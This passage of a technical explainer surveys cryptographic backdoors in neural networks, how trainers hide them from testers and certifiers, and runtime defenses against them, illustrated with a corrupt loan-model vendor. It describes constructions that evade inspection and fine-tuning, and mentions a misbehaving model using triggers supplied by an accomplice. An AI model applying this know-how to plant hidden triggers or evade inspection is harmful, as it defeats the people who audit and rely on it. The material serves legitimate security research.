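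A signature typically runs to at least several hundred bits, which may be too many for a loan form but fit easily in an image. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, placed a verifier beside image classifiers and hid the message and signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels. A 512-bit signature would use about 0.3% of the values in a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the eye can't see a change in the last bit of a pixel value.

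### Why testers find nothing

Suppose an efficient algorithm could find an input on which h̃ and h disagree. They disagree only where Verify accepts, so that input must contain a valid signature. A forger could then use the public key vk to attach a verifier to h, run the algorithm on the result, and read off a signature without the signing key. If the signature scheme is secure, no such algorithm exists.

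The argument still works if the algorithm receives the full description of h̃, since that includes vk but not sk. An expert who recognizes the verifier in the model can tell that something is wrong, but can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor. The two models give identical answers unless a query contains a valid signature. A black-box tester has a negligible probability of submitting such a query, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable.

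The effect on accuracy follows from the same argument. Let p be the total weight that D gives to validly signed inputs. A forger could simply draw one application from D and submit whatever is in its signature field, which would succeed with probability p. So p must be negligible, and

err(h̃) ≤ err(h) + p

This assumes that D is independent of the signing key. That is true of the applications the bank sets aside for testing, but not once Snoogle's customers start to apply.

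### Customers cannot copy the trigger

The signature backdoor is also what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. A customer who buys a cleaned application can use it but can't learn from it how to clean others.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers. Both have the model, but only the first can request triggered versions of as many inputs as it likes. Each tries to find two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, and the first may not reuse a triggered input it was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if, whatever strategy the first attacker uses, the second has one that succeeds almost as often. Many models could not meet a stricter definition that required both attackers to always fail, because ordinary classifiers often have such pairs even without a backdoor.

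The signature backdoor qualifies because the second attacker can generate its own key pair and swap its verification key into the model. It can then produce triggered inputs for the altered model, which lets it take Snoogle's role and answer all of the first attacker's requests. The first attacker eventually outputs a pair. If that pair depended on a new valid signature, the first attacker would have forged one. Except with negligible probability, the pair therefore exploits some weakness of the underlying classifier and also works on the original model.

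The proof relies on the signature covering w, the rest of the input. In the image attack by Ngo and colleagues, the signed message is a short text chosen by the attacker plus the image's true label. Someone who recovered the message and signature from one image could apparently copy them onto another, so this version seems to lose some of the protection.

### Hiding the backdoor in the random numbers

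The signature backdoor is in plain view of anyone who reads the weights. To hide one from white-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a training method in which much of the network is random to begin with. Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007. The trainer draws m random vectors g₁, …, g_m, with every coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and m random offsets b₁, …, b_m between 0 and 1. Each pair defines a feature of the input:

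φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The trainer keeps the features fixed and fits only the output weights w₁, …, w_m. The classifier outputs the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x). It is a neural network with one hidden layer, and with enough features it performs about as well as the Gaussian kernel, a standard method.

The dishonest trainer changes only how the vectors gᵢ are drawn. It picks a secret vector, bk, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −12.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds bk to the input:

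φᵢ(x + bk) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, bk⟩) ≈ −φᵢ(x)

Adding a half turn to a cosine's angle reverses the cosine's sign, and adding whole turns leaves it unchanged. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is 3.5, adding bk to the input changes the feature to cos(7.2π) ≈ −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the classification flips.

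This works for any output weights, so the trainer can fit them honestly, to the client's own data and by whatever method the client asks for. The proof requires that the weighted sum not be too close to zero, because the features reverse only approximately. Inputs with a sum that close to zero lie very near the boundary between the two answers and are easy to flip without a backdoor.

### Why the hidden direction is hard to see

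The doctored vectors come from a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. It is a variant of learning with errors (LWE), Regev's 2005 problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. In CLWE, a solver sees pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of standard normal values. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y, or

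z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. (This γ is a scale factor, not the distance bound in the definition of a backdoor.) The task is to decide which kind of pairs these are. Keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to one half gives the trainer its doctored gᵢ, with bk equal to γs.

The doctored vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction, so researchers call them "Gaussian pancakes". They look normal in every other direction. The layers are 1/γ apart, where γ is at least 2√d and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 10,000, they are at most 0.005 standard deviations apart. At any coarser scale, the vectors look normal in the secret direction too. Their variance there is almost exactly 1, so they can't be detected by spectral filters, which identify poisoned data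 by its excess variance.

A tester with unlimited computation could find the backdoor. For one candidate direction, the chance that an honest gᵢ lands within 0.001 of a half-integer is about 0.002, and the chance that all m of them do is 0.002ᵐ. When m is well above d, an honest network almost certainly has no direction that passes this test for every feature, so a fine enough search over all directions would reveal whether a network has the backdoor. The number of directions to search grows exponentially with d, and nobody knows a shortcut. The backdoor is therefore undetectable to efficient testers but not statistically undetectable.

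The proof that efficient testers fail starts by assuming that one of them could tell a backdoored network from a clean one. Someone given vectors of unknown origin, either normal or doctored, could then use them as the hidden layer, fit the output weights and run the tester on the network. The tester's output would show whether the vectors were doctored, which would solve a version of CLWE. Bruna and colleagues had already proved that an efficient solution to CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for hard lattice problems.

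As described so far, the trigger changes every coordinate of the input. In the paper, the trainer can reduce this by hiding the layered direction in a small random subset of the coordinates and drawing the others honestly. With 10,000 coordinates, the trigger might change only 100. The drawback is that the hidden problem then has only 100 dimensions. This doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns growth as inputs get larger, but a small trigger in a real model could have much less protection than the input size suggests.

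### Tampering with nothing but randomness

The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and corrupts only the vectors of random numbers it uses. The undetectability proof holds even if the trainer later shows the client those vectors, because no efficient test can distinguish them from normal ones.

A client who demanded proof that the company had run the right code on the right data could still receive a backdoored model, because the company could plant the backdoor through its choice of random numbers. Verified training would also have to cover the source of those numbers, for instance by having the client supply them. Cryptographers faced a similar problem in 2007, when Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that a random-number generator standardized by NIST, the US standards agency, might contain a backdoor. Concern grew after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

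Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network averages random ReLU features and answers +1 (approval) if the average exceeds a threshold. The dishonest trainer draws the weight vectors with slightly more variance in one secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average above the threshold, though adding any other vector of the same length would also raise the average somewhat. This backdoor can turn a rejection into an approval but not the reverse.

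Detecting the extra variance is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction that involves few coordinates and along which the data vary an unusual amount. When there are as many features as dimensions, honest vectors have a sample variance of nearly 4 in some directions by chance, so a secret direction with a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out.

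The hardness of sparse PCA rests on the planted clique conjecture. In a random network of a million people where each pair is acquainted with probability one half, the largest group of mutual acquaintances has no more than about 40 members. If someone secretly made 100 of these people all know one another, an unlimited search would therefore identify the planted group. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect a planted group much smaller than the square root of the population, which here is 1,000.

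### Further training

Training the model further on the bank's own data may not remove the backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a tiny change in it would affect the loss. The signature verifier rejects every input the bank can produce. If the verifier ends in a unit that stays at zero until a signature is valid, tiny changes to the verifier's weights have no effect on the output for those inputs, so their gradients are zero and training leaves them unchanged. Ngo and colleagues also note that fine-tuning does not affect a verifier kept separate from the network's weights.

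Goldwasser and colleagues proved the much more general result that any neural network with a yes-or-no output can be turned into one that computes exactly the same function but that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the loss. The new network consists of three copies of the original and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Altering one weight in a copy can change only that copy's output, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to the final unit's weights don't affect the vote either, so every gradient is exactly zero. The new network is about three times as large as the original and one layer deeper.

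The theorem covers only gradient descent. A large enough random change to many weights could disrupt two copies at once, and a client who finds that further training has no effect has good reason to be suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the Fourier and ReLU backdoors can be made to survive further training.

### Certificates of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers have developed training methods that help models resist such changes, and procedures meant to certify that a finished model is robust. Undetectable backdoors limit what these certification procedures can achieve.

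A trainer might have an undetectable backdoor for a training method whose models otherwise have no adversarial examples. Every input to the backdoored model then has an adversarial example, which is its triggered version. No efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from the clean one, so any efficient certifier must approve both almost equally often. It therefore either certifies models that an attacker can fool on every input or rejects models that are perfectly robust.

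The signature backdoor works with any training method, so the result applies to every certifier that only queries the model. A certifier that can inspect the weights could reject any network that contains a signature verifier. For such certifiers, the 2022 proofs cover only networks with random features.

A model can have a valid robustness certificate and still contain the Fourier backdoor. The client may insist on a method that makes the output layer provably robust to small changes in the features, and the company can comply without removing the backdoor. Adding bk changes the input only slightly, but it reverses every feature, which is a far larger change than the certificate covers.

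Backdoors also differ from the adversarial examples that models have naturally. Exploiting a backdoor requires the key, whereas anyone can look for a natural adversarial example. A backdoor can also be triggered by a much smaller change to the input. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, natural adversarial examples generally require a change of around √d, while a trigger needs only d raised to some small power. They also describe averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input, a partial remedy that doesn't require detecting the backdoor.

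### How much of the error budget a backdoor uses

Signature schemes are commonly designed so that a single guess succeeds with probability of at most about 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Such a backdoor would add no more than that to the error rate. An error budget of one in 10,000 is more than 10³⁴ times as large. If the bank tightened its budget to one in a trillion, which would take about three trillion clean tests to verify, the budget would still be more than 10²⁶ times as large as the backdoor's maximum addition to the error rate.

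This is because triggered inputs are a tiny share of all possible inputs, and ordinary applicants never submit them. There are still many of them. If inputs have 1,000 bits and 256 of those hold the signature, every combination of the remaining 744 bits has a valid signature, so at least 2⁷⁴⁴ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs are triggered.

In the Fourier network, every input x has a partner, x + bk, that gets the opposite answer, so there is no separate set of triggers. If D gave much weight to both partners in pairs with the same correct answer, the model would be wrong on one input in each such pair, and an accuracy test would reveal the errors. The undetectability proof rules that out whenever honest training yields accurate models.

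Tightening ε therefore does not rule out these backdoors. Their harm comes from inputs that someone creates with the key and submits, and the number of those inputs depends on how many customers Snoogle has.

The need for a sender also limits who can use such a backdoor. A model misbehaving on its own can use the backdoor only when a trigger appears in its inputs, so it could not use a trigger that never occurs in ordinary use unless an accomplice supplied it. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that spectral defenses would catch attempts to plant a white-box undetectable backdoor by poisoning the training data.

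### Limits of the constructions

The three backdoors have different strengths:

| | Signature | Fourier features | ReLU features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | One hidden layer of random features | One hidden layer of random features |
| Undetectable to | Black-box testers | White-box testers | White-box testers |
| Others can copy the trigger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of the trigger | Attacker picks the answer | Answer flips | −1 becomes +1 |
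| Survives gradient descent | Yes, in most natural versions | Open in 2022 | Open in 2022 |
| Unproved assumption | One-way functions exist | General lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Planted clique is hard |

The white-box proofs apply to networks whose hidden-layer weights stay fixed after the trainer samples them. Modern networks have many layers and usually start from random weights, but training changes all of those weights. The 2022 paper does not show that a backdoor planted in the initial weights would survive training, and it presents the construction as a proof of concept.

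A customer who has both the original and the cleaned application can recover the Fourier trigger with one subtraction, x′ − x = bk, and then clean anyone's application. If the bank obtained such a pair, it could confirm the backdoor immediately by adding bk to other inputs. Snoogle could hide this backdoor from an inspector who has only the model, but probably not for long from one who also buys its service.

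Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They point out that obfuscating the signature verifier (rewriting its code so that it still works but nobody can understand it) would not guarantee white-box undetectability, because the standard notion of obfuscation is too weak. They designed a verifier based on lattice signatures that fits in a network four layers deep and looks more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that testers would miss it.

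### The hardness assumptions and the lattice results of 2026

Nobody has proved any of the assumptions in the last row of the table. The existence of one-way functions is the safest, because most of modern cryptography would fail without them. This assumption also doesn't tie the trainer to a particular signature scheme. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. A trainer who had built a backdoor on HAWK would have reason to worry, but the theorem would still hold with another secure scheme.

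The same goes for a warning that US security agencies issued on December 2. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, and that the agencies did not consider these discoveries an immediate and widespread threat. One-way functions could still exist even if particular systems have weaknesses.

The Fourier backdoor depends on a more specific assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points made by adding whole-number multiples of a set of basis vectors. The assumption is that at least one of two standard problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm that works on every lattice. The first problem is to estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, and the second is to find a full set of short independent vectors, in each case to within a polynomial factor. The assumption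 has to rule out quantum algorithms even if the bank owns only ordinary computers, because the proof that connects CLWE to lattices uses a quantum algorithm.

Many practical cryptosystems use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the systems more efficient. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems about module lattices, a structured family that underlies several NIST standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. That is slightly more than polynomial and far less than exponential.

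The result describes what happens as n grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack makes certain structured lattices easier to break than generic ones of similar size, but only at extremely large n. The NIST schemes fix n at 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM (encryption) and ML-DSA (signatures) this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That is much worse than older attacks, which are already infeasible. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but considers it an open question whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. On December 3, NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

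The attack exploits algebraic structure, but the Fourier backdoor relies on an assumption about lattices in general, including those with no such structure. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that those systems are secure against quantum computers, but it did not assess CLWE or backdoors in neural networks. NIST's statement of confidence is about its own standards, so it has little bearing on the Fourier backdoor.

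*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) makes some progress on unstructured lattices too, giving an algorithm for ordinary LWE that provably takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) in some parameter ranges. The double logarithm grows very slowly, reaching only about 1.9 at n = 1,000, so the algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential time and far from the polynomial time that would contradict the assumption.

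Daniel Simon posed a more serious challenge in the summer of 2026 by claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted the claim in August. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that they showed the algorithm itself can't solve the problem it was designed for, so a better analysis would not fix it.

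If someone finds such an algorithm, the proof that the Fourier backdoor is undetectable will no longer hold, even for networks that companies have already delivered. Clients who kept the weights could then re-examine them, though they would still need a practical test for the hidden direction.

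## Catching a backdoor at the moment it is used, 2024

A bank that cannot tell whether Snoogle's model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular loan application triggers one, because the application itself is extra evidence. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input already works at this stage, but only if the model is smooth enough. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of runtime detection that does not require smoothness. The theory suits situations where the attacker gets one chance to modify the model, because the defender then acts last.

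A defender with unlimited computation almost always detects the backdoor if the error budget ε is far below one over the VC dimension of the class of models. But an efficient defender can fail no matter how small ε is.

### The game

Christiano and colleagues define success through a game between an attacker who knows the defender's method and a defender who has a full description of the model. Both know the class F that the model comes from, such as all the yes-or-no functions that networks of a given architecture can compute.

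1. The attacker picks an input distribution D and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on at most an ε share of inputs, weighted by D, and must disagree with f at x*.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender accepts or rejects.

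The defender wins by accepting the honest pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if f* breaks the rules of step 3. The defender may read the function's description and run the function on as many random inputs from D as time allows. Random guessing wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

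In the bank example, Snoogle builds an honest model, and then an applicant drawn at random from the bank's customers offers a bribe. Snoogle may change the model's decisions on up to an ε share of applications, as long as this applicant's decision flips. The bank later has one model and one application, and must judge whether the applicant paid.

If f is the target, step 3 requires err(f*) ≤ ε, so the attacker's limit is exactly the error budget. The defender has to decide whether the input triggers the backdoor, whereas mitigation, which Goldwasser and colleagues studied the same year, requires only that the outputs be safe to use.

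*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out that these rules help the attacker by letting it choose the distribution, which the paper keeps fixed in its own analysis, but help the defender by giving the attacker no influence over the trigger.

### Why the trigger has to be random

If attackers could choose the trigger, they would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input where the two differ. Nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered copy.

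Even a random trigger is not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single n-bit input and 0 on all others. This class is very simple, with a VC dimension of 1. Let D be uniform. An attacker who knows x* sets f to the indicator of x* and f* to the indicator of another random input. The two functions disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs, one of which is x*.

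Whichever way the coin lands, the defender now receives an indicator function and an unrelated input. The two cases differ only negligibly, and a slightly more careful choice of f* removes that difference, so the defender can only guess. In effect, the attacker started with a function that already had a special case at x* and produced f* by deleting that case.

Under the real rules, the attacker must choose f before x* is drawn at random. Then f almost certainly outputs 0 at x*, so f* must output 1 there, which makes it the indicator of x*. The defender wins nearly every time by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

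### The VC threshold

Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence any defense can achieve, with no limit on computation, is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

Here Θ(dε) means a quantity between two constant multiples of dε. The full proof gives the constants. The attacker can make the defender fail with probability at least (d − 1)ε/2, and the defender can keep the probability of failure below 15dε. These bounds hold until either figure reaches one half.

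Suppose the attacker faces d = 101 and ε = 1%. By the definition of VC dimension, there are 101 inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The attacker sets one of them, s, aside, gives each of the other 100 a probability of 1%, and picks an f that labels those 100 at random. The trigger is then drawn at random from the 100, and the attacker flips only its label. This uses exactly the 1% budget, and the altered function is still in F because F contains every labeling of these inputs. Random labels are still random after one is flipped, so the defender can't distinguish the altered function from the original and wins only half the time.

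With ε = 0.1%, the attacker can alter only inputs that come up at most 0.1% of the time. The 100 inputs then come up 10% of the time in total, and s comes up the other 90%. The defender can safely accept when s comes up and has to guess otherwise, so it wins 95% of games.

### Relearning the model from small samples

The defender receives a function g and an input z. If it knew the correct answer, f(z), it could compare that with g(z) and reject if they differed. It doesn't have f, but g agrees with f on nearly all inputs, so the defender runs g on a random sample of inputs and uses the labels to predict f(z). Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published a suitable prediction method in 1994. Given m − 1 labeled examples of any function in F, it predicts the label of a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m.

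A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input on which f* differs from f, and one such input could make the prediction wrong. Christiano and colleagues choose a sample size m of about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of including such an input below 1/5. They then repeat the procedure with fresh samples and reject if most of the predictions disagree with g(z).

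Suppose d = 100 and ε is one in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 inputs, and a prediction from a clean sample is wrong at most 0.05% of the time on average. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 99.85% of games. A vote over 2,000 samples would take about 400 million runs of g.

The proof adapts Hanneke and colleagues' result on targeted poisoning, where the unavoidable error was also of order d times the share of corrupted data. In this proof, the poisoned data comes from the suspect model.

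The method depends on the trigger being random. The d/m error rate is an average over inputs drawn from D, and it applies to x* because x* is drawn at random from D after the attacker has fixed f. An attacker who chose x* could look for an input that the predictor gets wrong even with clean data. The theorem also gives no guarantee about the cleaned applications in the Fourier backdoor, because they don't follow D.

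False alarms are a further difficulty. In the game, half of all cases are triggers, but in practice they might be one in a million. The proof limits false alarms in the example above to 0.1% of ordinary inputs, which would allow up to 1,000 false alarms for every real trigger. A bank could send flagged applications to a loan officer. A system that has to act immediately, or whose answers nobody can check, would have more trouble handling false alarms.

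Christiano and colleagues also describe a defense that does not relearn anything. The defender draws a single function h from F at random, strongly favoring functions close to g, and rejects if h(z) and g(z) differ. More precisely, the probability of drawing h is proportional to a starting probability, which the defender sets in advance, times

e^(−m × share of inputs on which h and g disagree)

Replacing f with f* changes that share by at most ε for any h, so it raises the probability of drawing h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. So if functions drawn near f are rarely wrong at x*, functions drawn near f* are also rarely wrong there. With a well-chosen starting distribution, the failure probability is of order dε·log(1/(dε)), only slightly worse than with voting. A defender might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the weights of g, which would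 take much less computation than training thousands of new models.

### Ordinary error budgets are far above the threshold

In 2019, Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian published nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension of ReLU networks. With W weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log W, and some networks reach the order of W·L·log(W/L). The bounds leave the constants unspecified, but if the constant were 1, a network with a billion weights in 50 layers would have a VC dimension of around a trillion. ARC uses a simpler rule, that the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, which would give a billion. The table applies the explicit constants from the proof to both figures and to two smaller ones.

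| VC dimension | Attacker can force a coin toss at ε of about | Defender is sure of 99% confidence at ε of about | Clean tests needed to verify the defender's ε (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 45 million |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4,500 trillion |

An error budget of one in 10,000 is too loose for a class with a VC dimension of about 10,000. For the network with a billion weights, it is between 100,000 and 100 million times the threshold. Nobody could run enough tests to verify that a model meets a budget below the threshold, although an attacker might choose to stay below it to avoid detection.

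These figures describe the worst case, in which D is concentrated on inputs that the network can label in any way, and the correct labels follow no pattern. Loan applications and X-rays don't fit that description. ARC acknowledges that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, but adds that a defense based on learning automatically benefits when networks learn better than the bounds suggest. For a real model and a natural distribution, the threshold could be much higher than 1/d, but the theorem does not give its value.

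### Defenders with limited time

The method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time, so the defense above is computationally infeasible for most classes. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p and a polynomial-time method that reaches any desired confidence 1 − δ whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), where n is the input length in bits. The condition on ε is necessary because no defense works when ε is too large, even with unlimited computation.

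Any class that an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn is also efficiently defendable. The defender replaces the slow predictor with the efficient learner, sets its error rate and failure probability to δ/12 each, and takes a vote as before. For 99% confidence, just over 900 votes are enough.

A function class can also be easy to defend but hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues proved this in the random-oracle model, an idealized setting in which every program can consult the same public table of random bits. Their class has one function for each n-bit key, and each function reads its answers from its own entries in the table. Any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose, and a defender who always accepts wins. A polynomial-time learner sees only labels that look random and cannot find the key that produced them.

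A defense that wins because no attack exists is not very informative, so the paper modifies the class. Each function's description may now include one special case, an input whose output is set separately. The attacker can always use this to change f at x*, but the defender can read the description and reject if z is the special case. Learning is still as hard as before.

Christiano and colleagues conjectured that the separation also holds in the ordinary model of computation if one-way functions exist, with pseudorandom functions replacing the random table. A pseudorandom function has a short key, and no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses without that key. The difficulty is that two keys might produce almost the same function, which would give the attacker a valid f*. This was still a conjecture (5.4) in the 2025 conference version, and it appears to be open as of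 December 2026.

### Hiding a change to one input

Efficient defense is impossible for a class as rich as polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. ARC says these circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. The impossibility proof uses two cryptographic tools.

The first is a puncturable pseudorandom function. Whoever holds its key K can derive a punctured key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input, x*. To someone who has only the punctured key, the output at x* looks random.

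A 1986 construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali has this property. It puts the key at the root of a binary tree and uses a generator to stretch the value at each node into two random-looking values, one for each branch. The bits of the input determine whether the path turns left or right at each level, and the output comes from the value at the end of the path. To puncture the key at x*, the owner gives out the values of the nodes just off the path to x*, one per level. These are enough to compute the output for every other input, but they don't help compute it for x*. With 256-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of 256 values.

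That punctured key reveals which input is missing, and a defender could compare that input with z, so the attacker also needs a way to hide the missing input.

The second tool, indistinguishability obfuscation, provides this. An obfuscator rewrites a circuit into another circuit that computes the same function. It is secure if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the obfuscated versions of any two circuits that have equal size and compute the same function. For example, "(a and b) or (a and c)" is equivalent to "a and (b or c)". If the two were padded to equal size and one was obfuscated, nobody could efficiently work out which one it was. Barak and colleagues began studying this kind of obfuscation in 2001, and Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions in 2021.

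Obfuscation alone doesn't hide the backdoor, since f and f* give different answers at x* and the guarantee covers only circuits that always agree. Christiano and colleagues bridge the gap with an intermediate circuit, f̃. D is uniform, and the attacker obfuscates all three of these programs:

| Program | Inputs other than x* | Input x* |
|---|---|---|
| f | Uses the full key K | Uses the full key K |
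| f̃ | Uses the punctured key | Outputs a stored bit, which is correct |
| f* | Uses the punctured key | Outputs a stored bit, which is reversed |

The proof moves from the honest pair to the backdoored pair in small steps, a technique that cryptographers call a hybrid argument.

- Replace (f, x) with (f, x*). Both x and x* are random inputs that have nothing to do with f, so nothing changes.
- Replace (f, x*) with (f̃, x*). The programs f and f̃ compute the same function, so obfuscation prevents any efficient defender from telling them apart.
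- Replace (f̃, x*) with (f*, x*). Only the stored bit changes. Suppose a defender could notice. Someone with just the punctured key could then store a guessed bit in the program, obfuscate it, run the defender on the result and learn whether the guess was right. But the missing output is supposed to look like a coin toss to that person.

An efficient defender's advantage over the whole chain is at most the sum of its advantages at each step. This sum is negligible, so the defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

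The attacker changed a single input, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ, the smallest change possible under a uniform distribution. The VC dimension of a class is at most the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions. With 256-bit inputs and billion-bit descriptions, the statistical theorem therefore limits the failure probability of a defender with unlimited computation to about 10⁻⁶⁷. However, no efficient test can detect the same backdoor.

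The hard case in the proof is a circuit that outputs pseudorandom bits, unlike any model a bank would buy. The theorem rules out an efficient defense that works for all circuits, but one may still exist for the models people train. Researchers have since applied obfuscation to language models too.

The result also depends on more than the hardness of learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that one-way functions are enough to make polynomial-size circuits impossible to learn efficiently, even under the uniform distribution and when the learner may query any input. The proof about defense also assumes obfuscation, though ARC suggests that a pseudorandom function whose punctured key conceals the missing input might be enough in place of obfuscation.

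### Attackers who can only poison data

The attacker in this game writes f* directly, as a dishonest trainer could, whereas a data poisoner has to get the backdoor into the model through training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this requirement deprives the poisoner of cryptographic protection.

Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the training process gets information about the verifier only from the labels on the poisoned examples, then it has learned the verifier from labeled examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples could run the same process and obtain an equally good copy. So a poisoner cannot install a verifier that is too hard to learn, such as one that checks a secret cryptographic key, and such a defender can reconstruct any verifier the poisoner does install.

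The argument assumes a representative supply of labeled triggers, so it does not help a defender who has never seen one. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem, which an attacker can make harder by keeping triggers rare. The argument also excludes other channels, such as the random numbers behind the Fourier backdoor or training inputs optimized with the secret key.

### The depth of a decision tree

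Decision trees can be defended without any learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branches left or right based on its value, and gives its answer at a leaf. Christiano and colleagues showed that if D is uniform and the tree has at most s leaves, the defender only needs to follow z to its leaf and reject if that leaf is too deep.

A backdoor in a decision tree has to sit at a deep leaf because it must affect very few inputs. A leaf that the tree reaches after checking k different bits covers a 2⁻ᵏ share of all inputs, so a wrong answer at a shallow leaf would exceed the error budget.

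Suppose s = 1,000 and the defender wants 99% confidence. The defender rejects an input if its leaf covers at most 1 in 100,000 inputs, which means a depth of 17 or more. An honest tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so at most 1% of inputs cause a false alarm.

Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*. Every input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along the two paths reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on all of these inputs. They make up at least a 2^−(a+b) share of all inputs, and this share can be at most ε. If ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, a + b must be at least 34. The trigger is a random input, so there is at least a 99% chance that a is 16 or less. In that case b is at least 18, and the defender rejects.

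This takes about as long as running the tree once. According to Christiano and colleagues, it is not known whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone. Efficient algorithms exist for learners who can choose which inputs to query, as the defender can because it holds the tree, but they generally need many queries. However, the faster check requires ε to be below about 1/s². An unlimited defender could tolerate an ε closer to 1/s, because the VC dimension of these trees is roughly s, up to a logarithmic factor.

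### Mechanistic defenses

Christiano and colleagues call a defense mechanistic if it examines how the model computes its answer on the suspicious input. The depth check is mechanistic in this sense, but relearning is not, because it uses only the model's answers on other inputs.

It would be natural to extend the idea to Boolean formulas by looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample. Let f be "xₙ and xₙ₋₁", and let f* also output 1 when x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are all 1. The two differ only on the input 1, …, 1, 0. Written in the obvious way, f* contains a part that checks whether x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are all 1, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ on a random input, so its activation would give the trigger away. For n = 4, though, an attacker can write f* as

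((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

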